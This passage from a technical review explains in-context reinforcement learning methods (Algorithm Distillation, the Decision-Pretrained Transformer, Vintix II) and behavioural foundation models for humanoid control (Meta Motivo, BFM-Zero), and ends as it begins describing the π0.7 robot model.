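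## Algorithm Distillation and Vintix II: adapting to a task without changing weights

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from recordings, but neither could get better at a new game by playing it. AdA could improve at new tasks by attempting them, but only after training on 100 billion steps of its own play. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer are meant to produce the same kind of in-context adaptation using only a fixed dataset and ordinary prediction training. *Vintix II* applies the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to 209 tasks.

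### Imitating a learner

Recordings of an expert show what it does once it has nothing left to learn. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the learning itself. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved its whole history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from what came before it:

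loss = −Σ log P(action at step t | history before t, observation at t)

The transformer is trained only to imitate, but the policy it imitates keeps improving. To predict the next episode well, it has to infer from the context how good the learner is and how the latest rewards will change the learner's behaviour. In a new task, the transformer fills the context with its own attempts and keeps predicting what a learner with that history would do next, which tends to be slightly better than what the learner did before.

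Laskin and colleagues tested this on tasks that no fixed policy could solve reliably. In Dark Room, the agent knows its position on a nine-by-nine grid but has to find an invisible goal within 20 steps. In Dark Key-to-Door, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be in any of 81 positions, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. A third environment was a 3D maze seen through camera images. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the maze, although RL² had trained online for a billion steps.

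The best evidence for the explanation is a control experiment. The team trained the same network with the same loss on expert episodes only, and in most environments the resulting model failed to explore or improve. When they started both models with recordings of a half-trained policy, the expert-trained model stayed at about that policy's level, while Algorithm Distillation improved until it was nearly optimal.

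The context also has to be long enough to contain some improvement. Signs of learning first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

Algorithm Distillation can learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. In one test, the transformer trained on only every tenth episode of each history. Neighbouring episodes in its training data were ten episodes of progress apart, so it learned to make larger improvements from one episode to the next. The original algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

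### The cost of long histories

*Vintix II* uses data from about 200 tasks, but Algorithm Distillation may need histories from thousands of separate training runs, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024). In-context learning ability can also fade as pretraining continues, and the network then relies on what its weights have memorised.

Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation, because several episodes have to fit in the context at once. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, add a second transformer that compresses the history. Whenever the recent record fills up, it summarises that record and the previous summary in a fixed number of learned tokens.

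They tested the idea on slot-machine problems with an interruption in the middle. The agent made 50 pulls, went through a stretch of random actions with no reward, then made 50 more pulls on the same machines. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation with a short context lost the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. The compressed version was trained with interruptions of 50 steps but also worked with 100 and 200. A version with a context long enough for the whole training history got much worse at those lengths.

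### Predicting the best action

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, doesn't imitate a learner at all. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example from four parts: a random task, a sample D of interactions with that task, a query state s and the best action a* in that state. The interactions can be poor or even random, because the network only has to predict a*:

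loss = −E [ Σⱼ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ) ]

Here M is the network's predicted probability and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions in the sample, so the network is trained to predict from both few and many interactions. In a new task, D starts empty. The agent samples an action from the prediction, adds the result to D and repeats.

This loss does not reward exploration, but the agent explores anyway, and a two-armed bandit with two equally common tasks shows why. In task L, the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the right arm 20%. In task R, these probabilities are reversed. The correct label is always "left" in task L and "right" in task R.

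| Interactions so far | Probability of task L | DPT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Left 50%, right 50% |
| Left paid | 80% | Left 80%, right 20% |
| Left paid twice | 94% | Left 94%, right 6% |
| Left paid, then right paid | 50% | Left 50%, right 50% |

In the second row, a payout from the left arm is four times as likely in task L as in task R. Therefore, 80% of the training examples with this context have the label "left", and the loss is lowest when the network gives "left" a probability of 80%. Sampling an arm from that prediction is equivalent to drawing a task at random according to its current probability and playing the best arm for that task. This is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, a well-established exploration strategy in which the agent tries both arms while it is uncertain and settles on one as evidence accumulates.

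Algorithm Distillation would instead train the transformer to copy the recorded learner. If the learner raises its chance of pulling left from 50% to only 52% after one payout, the transformer learns to predict 52%. Ma and colleagues argue that Algorithm Distillation is also a form of posterior sampling, because its ideal prediction averages the source algorithm's behaviour over the tasks that are likely given the history. But they define the source algorithm as choosing actions from the history alone, so with a complete history its behaviour is the same whichever task is the true one, and the average is the same as copying the algorithm.

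### When the theory applies

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, under conditions that matter for larger systems.

- The network must fit its training distribution perfectly.
- The actions in D may depend only on what the player had observed. If an expert who knows the task chose them, the choices themselves reveal the answer.
- For tasks with several steps, the proof covers a modified DPT that also receives the actions it has already chosen in the current episode. Without them, it could act on one guess about the task at one step and on a different guess at the next.

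Their performance guarantee for new tasks also weakens in proportion to how much more common a task is at test time than in pretraining, and it does not cover tasks that could not have appeared in pretraining.

In experiments with five-armed bandits, DPT did as well as standard exploration algorithms. In a ten-by-ten version of Dark Room with 20 held-out goals, DPT achieved a return of 61.5 when given recordings of random behaviour that averaged 1.1. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same recordings, which makes sense because it is trained to improve on its context gradually.

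DPT's main practical difficulty is that someone has to supply the best actions. Lee and colleagues found that actions from ordinary trained agents worked nearly as well, and that DPT still beat Algorithm Distillation when both used data from the same agents. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, DPT scored higher than their compressed version of Algorithm Distillation on Dark Key-to-Door but lower on Dark Room.

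*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises both methods for imitating their data without maximising reward. It adds value estimates to the transformer so that the model can combine good parts of different recordings, and reports the clearest gains when the recordings are poor.

### How Vintix II trains

The first Vintix, from 2025, used Algorithm Distillation to learn from several domains at once but did poorly on unseen tasks. *Vintix II* switches to DPT. Its dataset contains about 710 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, simulated walkers, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings.

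For each task, the team obtained a demonstrator. Most were agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the home-energy tasks used an optimisation program and some control problems used classical controllers with access to hidden variables. The team added varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings also covered situations a competent policy would avoid. They then labelled every situation with the action the demonstrator would have taken there without the noise. For example, a recording might show a car drifting towards the verge, labelled with the action that steers it back to the road.

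The network has 928 million parameters and a context of 4,096 transitions, which it receives in shuffled order. The team removed the colours from the Kinetix levels, so the network has to infer from rewards which shapes should touch.

DPT explores by sampling from its predictions. This is easy with two arms, but most of these tasks have continuous actions. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1. A network that predicts the average action steers to 0 and hits the obstacle. Earlier versions of DPT for continuous actions predicted a bell curve, which has only one peak and so can't represent both choices either.

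Vintix II uses flow matching, which trains the network to turn random noise into actions. Training mixes a noise vector x₀ with the correct action a*:

x = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a*, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1

The network receives x, t and a summary of the context, and learns to predict a* − x₀, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in 32 small steps. Some starting points lead to −1 and others to +1, which matters most when the context is short, because several tasks, each with its own best action, are still possible.

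### Results on held-out tasks

The team held out 46 tasks from nine domains and tested the tenth, MuJoCo, by changing the physics of its training tasks. In the main test, the model received up to 2,500 transitions of the demonstrator performing the new task. It then averaged 102% of the demonstrator's score on MetaDrive, 100% on ControlGym, 92% on SinerGym and 78% on CityLearn. The table gives the range of scores on individual tasks, where 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches the demonstrator.

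| Domain | What is new | With demonstrations | Starting with no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Road layouts and obstacles | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| ControlGym | Three control problems | 1.0 | −4.5 to 1.0 |
| SinerGym | Weather, for the same buildings | 0.7 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| CityLearn | The last two months of the year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Industrial-Benchmark | Higher machine settings | 0.8 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
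| MuJoCo | Gravity and viscosity | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World | Five robot-arm tasks | 0.0 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Kinetix | Six levels | −0.1 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| HumEnv | Three humanoid movements | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Bi-DexHands | Four two-handed tasks | −1.2 to 0.3 | −1.3 to 0.3 |

The high scores mostly come from domains where the new tasks closely resemble the training tasks. For example, a heating controller trained on a building in hot and cool climates is tested on the same building in a mixed one. Judging by the task names, two of the four MetaDrive test roads also appear in training, with traffic cones added or removed.

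Results are much less even when the task itself is new. With demonstrations, the robot arm could lock a door, unlock one and insert an object by hand almost perfectly, but it scored zero at picking an object from a bin and at closing a box. On Kinetix, the model matched the demonstrator on most of its 42 training levels but on only one of the six held-out levels. Forty-two levels may be too few, given how many CoinRun and Procgen agents needed before they generalised. The humanoid results have at least partly a different explanation, since the model also did badly on several of the humanoid training tasks.

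Vintix II beat its predecessor by 63 percentage points on the held-out Meta-World tasks, 17 on Bi-DexHands and 4 on MuJoCo. It also trained on 3.2 times as much data and generated actions in a new way, so these gains can't all be credited to DPT.

### Learning without demonstrations

When a prompt contains demonstrations of the new task, the model can succeed by imitating the right actions, without learning from reward. This is useful, and GEN-1.5 does something similar with a physical robot, but the tests that start with an empty context are a better measure of in-context *reinforcement* learning.

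The team reports that starting without a prompt made little difference in eight of the ten domains. In some of them, this may be because there was little to adapt to. A policy that can see the road ahead can drive on a new one without remembering earlier attempts, and on the MetaDrive training tasks the model was already close to the demonstrator in its first episode. In such cases, similar scores with and without a prompt are weak evidence of adaptation.

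All Meta-World tasks use the same robot and observation format, so the model has to identify the task from its context. Without demonstrations, the score for locking a door fell from 1.0 to 0.6, for unlocking one from 0.9 to 0.2, and for inserting an object from 1.0 to 0.1. Even on five training tasks, including pushing a coffee cup, the model scored 1.0 with demonstrations and 0.0 without, because it had learned the tasks but could not identify them. The worst result on any held-out task was on a ControlGym problem based on the Schrödinger equation, where the score fell from 1.0 to −4.5, far below random behaviour.

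The model adapts to new goals within familiar tasks. When the team moved the target positions in the 45 Meta-World training tasks, the model averaged 85% of the demonstrator's score without demonstrations. REGENT, an agent that looks up similar situations in recorded examples, scored 3 percentage points lower with 100 demonstrations per task.

The team also checked whether the model's predictions narrow as the context grows, as posterior sampling requires. They sampled 100 actions for the same situation with 0 to 500 transitions of demonstrations in the context, and the actions became steadily more alike. This doesn't establish posterior sampling, because an imitator would also become more certain after seeing more demonstrations. The prompts also break Lee and colleagues' condition that the actions in the context reveal nothing beyond what the player had observed. The team concludes that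 exploration remains limited.

### Ten domains without a common format

Vintix II is less general than its list of domains suggests, because it cannot handle a task with a new observation and action format. It groups tasks by format, and each group has its own small networks for reading observations and producing actions. The groups share only the transformer between those networks.

A held-out Bi-DexHands task called hand-over shows the problem. Its observations have 398 numbers and its actions have 40, a combination absent from training. The model could not attempt the task, so the team recorded a score of 0. Gato's tokens let it accept a new format, though it would not necessarily perform well.

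It is also unclear how much the domains help one another. *Vintix II* reports no comparison with models of the same design trained on single domains, so the shared transformer could be learning something general about adaptation or storing ten fairly separate skills. More data might help in either case. The model has fewer than one training transition per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation for language models is about 20 tokens per parameter. If each transition counts as one token, meeting that recommendation would take around 18.6 billion transitions, 26 times the current dataset.

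### Designing the tasks instead of collecting them

The Vintix II team built its training distribution from the tasks that existing simulators offered. Zighem and Vie argue that the central question should instead be which distribution of decision problems makes pretraining most useful, and that researchers can generate such problems from scratch. Models for spreadsheet-like data are already trained this way. TabPFN, for example, learned to make predictions on real tables by training on synthetic ones.

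The idea has some precedent. Zighem and Vie acknowledge that the RL² experiments included randomly generated decision problems. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), OmniRL trained on a vast range of them, but only with discrete states and actions. *ICR-RL* itself avoids reinforcement learning pretraining by treating the problem as predicting numbers from examples and using TabPFN to make the predictions.

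In Zighem and Vie's proof of concept, the generator varies how states connect, how unpredictable the transitions are and how rare rewards are. The network takes as input a fixed-size table with one row for each state-action pair. Each row records how often the agent tried that action in that state, the average reward and how often each next state followed. A grid of 25 squares with four actions needs 100 rows of 27 numbers.

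The network passes information between rows along the observed transitions, in repeated rounds. Each round moves information about a reward one step further back, as the value of the goal spread up the column of squares in the first example of reinforcement learning. The team trained with 20 rounds and found that 24 worked slightly better at test time, but performance dropped sharply with far more or far fewer rounds.

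As with DPT, the training target is the best action given the available evidence, and nothing directly teaches the network to explore. It still learned the small grid worlds and FrozenLake in far fewer episodes than standard algorithms. Given only a fixed set of random behaviour, it was competitive with a pessimistic offline algorithm that the team had tuned for FrozenLake.

These tests are closer to the training distribution than they may appear, because the generator uses grids as one of its layouts. A five-by-five grid world is therefore a new problem of a familiar kind. The same qualification applies to Vintix II's new weather and new roads. It follows from the theory behind DPT, which implies that a model that learns how likely different tasks are can be confidently wrong about a task that its training made very unlikely.

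Synthetic problems make the qualification easier to investigate, since a researcher can widen the generator and measure what changes. Extending the method from tables to robots and games is harder. A table for 500 states and four actions has about a million entries, and a camera image has no numbered state to look up. Zighem and Vie suggest describing each state by a list of features, so that the network can use data from similar states it has visited, but they have not yet built this version. They also leave open how well the method works when the generator is a poor match for the real task. This matters most early on, when the table is nearly empty and the network relies mainly on what it learned from generated problems.

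## Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero: policies that take a reward function as their prompt

Vintix II could infer its goal only from demonstrations or from the rewards it received while acting. Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid, and BFM-Zero, which controls a physical one, can take a reward function before they act. A short calculation turns the reward function into a list of numbers, which the policy uses as its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call such policies behavioural foundation models.

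### Separating the reward from the future

A Q-function mixes two kinds of information: where a policy will go, and how much reward it will find there. When the reward changes, the old Q-function is no longer valid. The successor measure contains only the first kind of information. For a policy that takes action a in state s, it gives the expected discounted time the policy will then spend in each state s′:

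M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(state at step t + 1 is s′), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

An agent starts in the middle of three squares in a row. On each step it can move left, stay or move right, and γ is 0.5. If it moves right and stays there, it spends 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units of discounted time in the right-hand square. If it moves left first, then heads right and stays there, it spends 1 unit on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 0.5 on the right.

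To get the policy's value for a reward function r, we can add up the discounted rewards state by state instead of step by step:

Q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × E[reward at step t + 1] = Σ_s′ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

The value is therefore the successor measure weighted by the reward. If only the right-hand square gives a reward of 1, moving right is worth 2 and moving left first is worth 0.5. If the reward changes, weighting the same successor measure by the new reward gives the policy's new value.

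### From a reward to a policy

This makes it easy to evaluate one policy for any reward, but the best policy usually changes with the reward. Earlier methods based on successor features could select a policy for a new reward, but only if the reward was a weighted sum of features that someone had chosen in advance. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes these methods as an early form of behavioural foundation model. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) had the model learn the features as well.

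They train a whole family of policies π_z, each identified by a vector z of d numbers. A forward network F summarises where π_z will go after a given state and action. A backward network B summarises how a given state can be reached. Training makes their product approximate the successor measure of every policy in the family:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that lies in state s′. Putting this into the formula for the value gives

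Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ_s′ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′) = F(s, a, z) · E[r(s)B(s)]

The last term is an average over the training data and doesn't depend on the policy. Touati and Ollivier use it as the prompt, and define the policy to match:

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z

With this z, F · z is the Q-function of π_z for the new reward. The policy therefore takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, which is the standard condition for optimality. This guarantee is exact only if F and B reproduce the successor measure without error.

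For the three squares, suppose the training data cover each square equally and B gives each one its own coordinate: (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The prompt is then the list of rewards, and F lists the discounted time the agent spends in the left, middle and right squares. The agent starts in the middle.

| Rewards, and so z | F and value if it moves left | F and value if it stays | F and value if it moves right | Choice |
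|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5), worth 0.5 | (0, 1, 1), worth 1 | (0, 0, 2), worth 2 | Right |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0), worth 1 | (0, 2, 0), worth 2 | (0, 1, 1), worth 1 | Stay |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0), worth 2 | (1, 1, 0), worth 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1), worth 0.5 | Left |

The same two networks produce all three rows. The times in F differ between rows because the agent's later moves also depend on z.

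Training needs only recorded transitions and randomly chosen values of z. The algorithm compares the future predicted from one state with the future predicted from the next, much as Q-learning compares values. The networks learn from every transition because each one reaches some state.

A prompt can also specify a state to reach, in which case the user sets z to B of that state. To avoid other states on the way, the user subtracts some multiple of their B vectors from z.

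### What a short prompt leaves out

Suppose z has only one dimension, and B is −1 for the left square, 0 for the middle and 1 for the right. A reward only in the middle gives z = 0, the same prompt as no reward. A reward of 5 in the middle and 1 on the right gives the same prompt as a reward of 1 on the right alone. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, this agent would leave the middle square and head right, even though its user had specified the reward correctly.

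Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, although the model blurred the exact location of rewards. A designer who knows which aspects of the state will matter can limit B to those, as Touati and Ollivier did for Ms. Pac-Man by training B only on the player's position.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that if rewards can depend on actions as well as states, an exact representation requires z to have at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how often people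 would want such rewards.

They also point out that training is circular. F predicts where the policies go but also defines those policies, so its target moves whenever F changes, and training is not guaranteed to converge. Their simpler method, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. This gives up the guarantee of optimal behaviour, which the original method could not achieve in practice, but it makes training more stable and raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average across ten simulated domains.

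### When the reward is unknown

The prompt formula needs a sample of states with known rewards. A user who can write the reward as a program can run it on stored states, but no such program can be written if the reward comes from a person's reactions or from future electricity prices. In those cases, Touati and Ollivier would run an exploration policy again to collect rewards. Bagot instead proposes exploring with the behavioural foundation model itself.

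At each step, Bagot's algorithm estimates z from the rewards seen so far. It then chooses a prompt whose policy should either earn a high reward or visit states that would make the estimate more certain. On a nine-by-nine grid, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps, although labelling all 81 squares would have taken fewer samples. The experiment shows that an agent can search for its own prompt. However, the test rewards fitted the model's features exactly, apart from some noise, and the method would fail on any reward that those features cannot express.

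### Why a humanoid needs human motion

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, April 2025) applied the forward-backward method to a body that is much harder to control, a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts. Thirty times a second, the policy receives 358 numbers describing the humanoid's pose and movement and outputs 69 numbers.

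Earlier forward-backward models learned offline from data collected by exploration algorithms. A humanoid that explores without guidance will mostly fall over, so its data contain few examples of walking or jumping. The training objective doesn't favour useful behaviour either, so a policy for twitching on the floor counts as much as one for walking. When the representation has few dimensions and the data are poor, the learned policies tend to collapse into a handful that do badly on the tasks people care about.

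FB-CPR addresses this problem by adding human motion-capture recordings and letting the policies practise in the simulator. The training set contains 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours, of people doing activities such as walking, dancing and housework. The recordings show how the body moved but contain no motor commands, so the policies can't just imitate recorded actions.

Training combines two objectives:

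- Each recording gets a prompt, the average of B over its frames. A second network, the discriminator, receives a body state and a prompt, and learns to tell whether the state came from the matching recording or from the policy. The policy earns a reward for states that the discriminator takes for human ones.
- The policy also maximises F · z, as in the original method, for prompts that come from recordings, from single poses and from random vectors.

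The discriminator takes the prompt as input, so the policy cannot score well with it by walking when the prompt came from a dance. Removing the prompt from the discriminator's input made the humanoid worse at following recordings. Removing F · z from the policy's objective made it worse at both following recordings and earning new rewards. Human data alone therefore does not explain the results.

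### Meta Motivo against specialists

The team tested the resulting model, Meta Motivo, zero-shot on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 recordings kept out of training. For comparison, they trained a separate agent from scratch on each reward and pose with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one on each recording with PHC, a motion-tracking method. They also trained a larger Meta Motivo with a modified architecture.

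| Test | Specialists | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on new rewards | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Target poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Held-out recordings followed throughout | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On reward tasks, the smaller model averaged 61% of the specialists' scores and the larger one 72%. These percentages don't subtract the score of a random policy, so they may overstate Meta Motivo's performance. The smaller model followed 83% of both the training and held-out recordings, so it had no generalisation gap on this measure.

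Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to label stored states with a new reward, compute the prompt and run a 300-step episode. A planning method with access to the true simulator scored 17.8% higher but took at least half an hour per episode.

The specialists' higher returns did not always mean better behaviour. Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the same tasks. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of comparisons and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify a normal gait, which Meta Motivo learns from motion recordings. But on target poses, the specialists were clearly more successful.

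Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether a large fixed dataset could replace acting during training. They trained an offline version of the forward-backward method on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had gathered, with the same number of updates, and it did substantially worse than FB-CPR. Even a broad record of good behaviour was a poor substitute here, so this part of the language-model approach does not transfer easily.

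Meta Motivo has trouble with movements on the ground and sometimes falls or stands unnaturally. It senses only its own body, so it cannot handle objects or find its way around obstacles.

### A simpler way to learn the features

The forward-backward objective may be more complicated than necessary. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) learns the features of a state by predicting the features of the states that follow it. This objective doesn't involve a policy, so it avoids the circularity that Zheng and colleagues describe. On its own, the objective makes the features of different states too similar, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. The paper adds a penalty that keeps the features distinct.

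This method, called RLDP, averaged 586 across 16 tasks with four simple simulated bodies, compared with 576 for the forward-backward method and 170 for features from an untrained network. Results on individual tasks varied widely. For example, the forward-backward method scored 977 on making a two-legged walker flip, while RLDP scored 493. On the 45 humanoid rewards, RLDP was broadly competitive with the other methods.

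Its advantage was clearer on datasets that cover few kinds of behaviour, where it beat every rival on five of six tasks. Jeen had found that the forward-backward method probably struggles with such data because it overestimates the value of actions missing from the recordings. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset. The standard method failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that assigned low values to missing actions reached both.

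RLDP replaces only the method for learning features. It still learns a family of policies and their successor measures, and its humanoid version still uses motion recordings. The results therefore support using a reward function as a prompt, but suggest that one particular training objective may not be necessary.

### BFM-Zero on a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (November 2025) adapted FB-CPR for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, using 40 motion-capture recordings of several minutes each. A real robot can't measure everything that is available in simulation, so the policy received only a history of sensor readings and actions, while the networks that evaluated it during training also received the full simulated state. During training, they also varied masses, friction and other physical properties,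 pushed the robot, and penalised movements that could damage it.

These changes reduced performance in simulation. Compared with an idealised version with full information and fixed physics, the version for the real robot did 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse on target poses and 25.9% worse on rewards. For one reward that the team examined closely, a few attempts went very badly. The team suspects that the prompt was unreliable because they computed it from a small random sample of states recorded under varying physics.

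On the physical robot, one model followed dances, fighting moves and several styles of walking without further training. It also followed movements extracted from ordinary video. When the robot could not reach a target pose, it settled into a natural position close to that pose. Simple reward functions made it sit, crouch, raise its arms or move at a chosen speed.

Users could also combine tasks by adding their rewards, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. The prompt formula is linear, so adding two rewards adds their prompts before any rescaling. The policy is not linear, so the resulting movement need not be a simple mixture of the original two.

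The robot stayed upright when people kicked it and took several running steps after a hard shove. When someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its target pose. The demonstrations are impressive, but the team chose the tasks and reported no success rates on the hardware.

### When the physics changes

Unlike the original forward-backward method, BFM-Zero was trained under varied physics and has a history of sensor readings from which to detect differences. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, May 2025) showed that simply adding recordings from several environments to the training data can make the original method perform worse.

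Suppose two buildings look the same from where the agent stands, but the open door is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The forward network receives the same input in both, so it predicts an average of the two futures. The resulting policy may be wrong in both buildings, even if both were in the training data.

The first fix, Belief-FB, adds a transformer that reads a short recording of random movement in the current environment and summarises its dynamics for the forward network. A second version, Rotation-FB, also assigns policies for different dynamics to different regions of the prompt space. On unseen layouts of a four-room grid, the original method scored 0.15, Belief-FB 0.40 and Rotation-FB 0.61. A model given an exact label for each training layout scored 0.90 on those layouts but 0.10 on new ones, so it had memorised the training layouts.

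Broader data helped once the model could distinguish the environments. Belief-FB improved rapidly as the number of training layouts rose to about 25, while the original method stayed near random performance. Bobrin and colleagues call this zero-shot, but under this report's definitions it is in-context adaptation, because the agent needs a recording from the new environment before it starts. Random movement may also reveal too little in a more complicated environment.

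### Searching for a better prompt

When the calculated prompt works badly, the policy family may still contain a good policy for the task. Searching over z may find it without changing any weights. Prompt tuning in language models similarly adjusts numbers in the input while keeping the network's weights fixed.

Li and colleagues tried this after fixing a 4 kg weight to the G1's torso. With the original prompt for standing on one leg, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better prompt in simulation, repeatedly sampling prompts and concentrating on those that worked best. With the new prompt, the real robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. When the ground friction changed, a similar search over a sequence of prompts reduced the tracking error of a leap by about 29%.

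*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt search more systematically, on 64 tasks and four kinds of behavioural foundation model, including Meta Motivo. One of its methods, LoLA, starts from the zero-shot prompt and samples several others near it. It runs each from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, then moves the current prompt towards those that received more reward than the rest. Because LoLA uses the actual rewards, it can make up for information the original prompt left out.

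Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved on zero-shot performance by about 10% for the simpler bodies and 40% for the humanoid. The policies it found were already in the pretrained families, so the original prompts had not selected the best policy available. LoLA has to return to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot. A second method, ReLA, avoids this by training a small network to estimate the value of whatever the original prompt missed. ReLA reached similar performance on the simpler bodies after 300 episodes, but its performance sometimes dropped before improving.

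Updating all the policy's weights did much worse over the same short period. On the humanoid, every version of this approach soon destroyed the pretrained skills and did not recover them quickly. Tuning the prompt adjusts only hundreds of numbers, rather than millions of weights, and each prompt still selects a policy shaped by pretraining. Jeen likewise found that none of the models tested consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 steps of online fine-tuning.

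These results don't rule out fine-tuning the weights with reward, which worked well for NetHack agents and the robot policy π*0.6. Sikchi and colleagues did not try penalising large departures from the starting policy, and most of their weight-updating baselines had to learn a value estimate from scratch. Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB is an efficient starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. For a few dozen episodes of practice, though, searching over the prompt is better supported by the evidence.

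## π0.7: robot control built on a vision-language model

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero can take a reward function as a prompt, but they cannot see objects, and few people could write a reward function for a neatly folded shirt. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words. Developers make one by training a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text, to output robot movements. SIMA 2 applies the same idea to video games.

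Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0.7, in April 2026. It can make espresso without task-specific fine-tuning and fold shirts on a robot for which it had no folding data. Nearly all the evidence about π0.7 comes from the company's own experiments, so independent tests of closely related models are also useful.

### From words to movements

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model". Like Gato, RT-2 outputs movements as tokens, but it starts from a pretrained vision-language model instead of random weights. Developers can keep mixing ordinary image and text data into a token-based model's training, which helps the model retain its understanding of language. However, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that tokens are poorly suited to delicate, continuous movements.

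Physical Intelligence's first model, π0 (2024), added an action expert to a vision-language model. The action expert is a smaller transformer that reads the vision-language model's internal activations and produces continuous movements. The company argued at the time that a generalist robot policy could later specialise in new tasks with only modest amounts of data. π0.5 (2025) was trained on more varied data and designed to work in unfamiliar homes. It also used short pieces of text to specify the next step of a longer task, such as opening the fridge door while cleaning a kitchen.

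π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million are in the action expert and most of the rest come from Google's open model Gemma 3. The action expert turns random noise into actions by flow matching, as Vintix II does, but it produces 50 actions at once. Most of the robots take 50 actions per second, so each sequence covers one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions, then switches to a new sequence based on more recent images. Computing a sequence takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, which would be too slow if the model had to produce each action separately, every 20 milliseconds.

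The model learns by imitation. For each moment in a recording, training raises

log P(next 50 actions | recent observations, prompt)

The action expert starts with random weights, and its early errors could damage what the vision-language model learned in pretraining. Physical Intelligence therefore stops the action expert's training signal from changing the vision-language model, which instead learns about movement by predicting a tokenised version of the same actions.

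### A prompt that describes how to do the task

Earlier models in the series received only a short task description. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Example | How often training omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask text | "Pick up the peeler", within the task of peeling vegetables | In 30% of the examples that have subgoal images |
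| Subgoal images | Pictures of what the cameras should soon see | In 75% of examples |
| Speed, quality and mistake labels | 8,000 steps, quality 5 out of 5, no mistake | All three together in 15% of examples, and each one separately in 5% |
| Control mode | Commands for joints or for the gripper's position | Never |

The random omissions let people use π0.7 with only some parts of the prompt. Most examples omit subgoal images for this reason and also because the images reduce the policy's need to interpret the instruction. When the policy can see both the present and the near future, it mainly has to work out which movement connects them.

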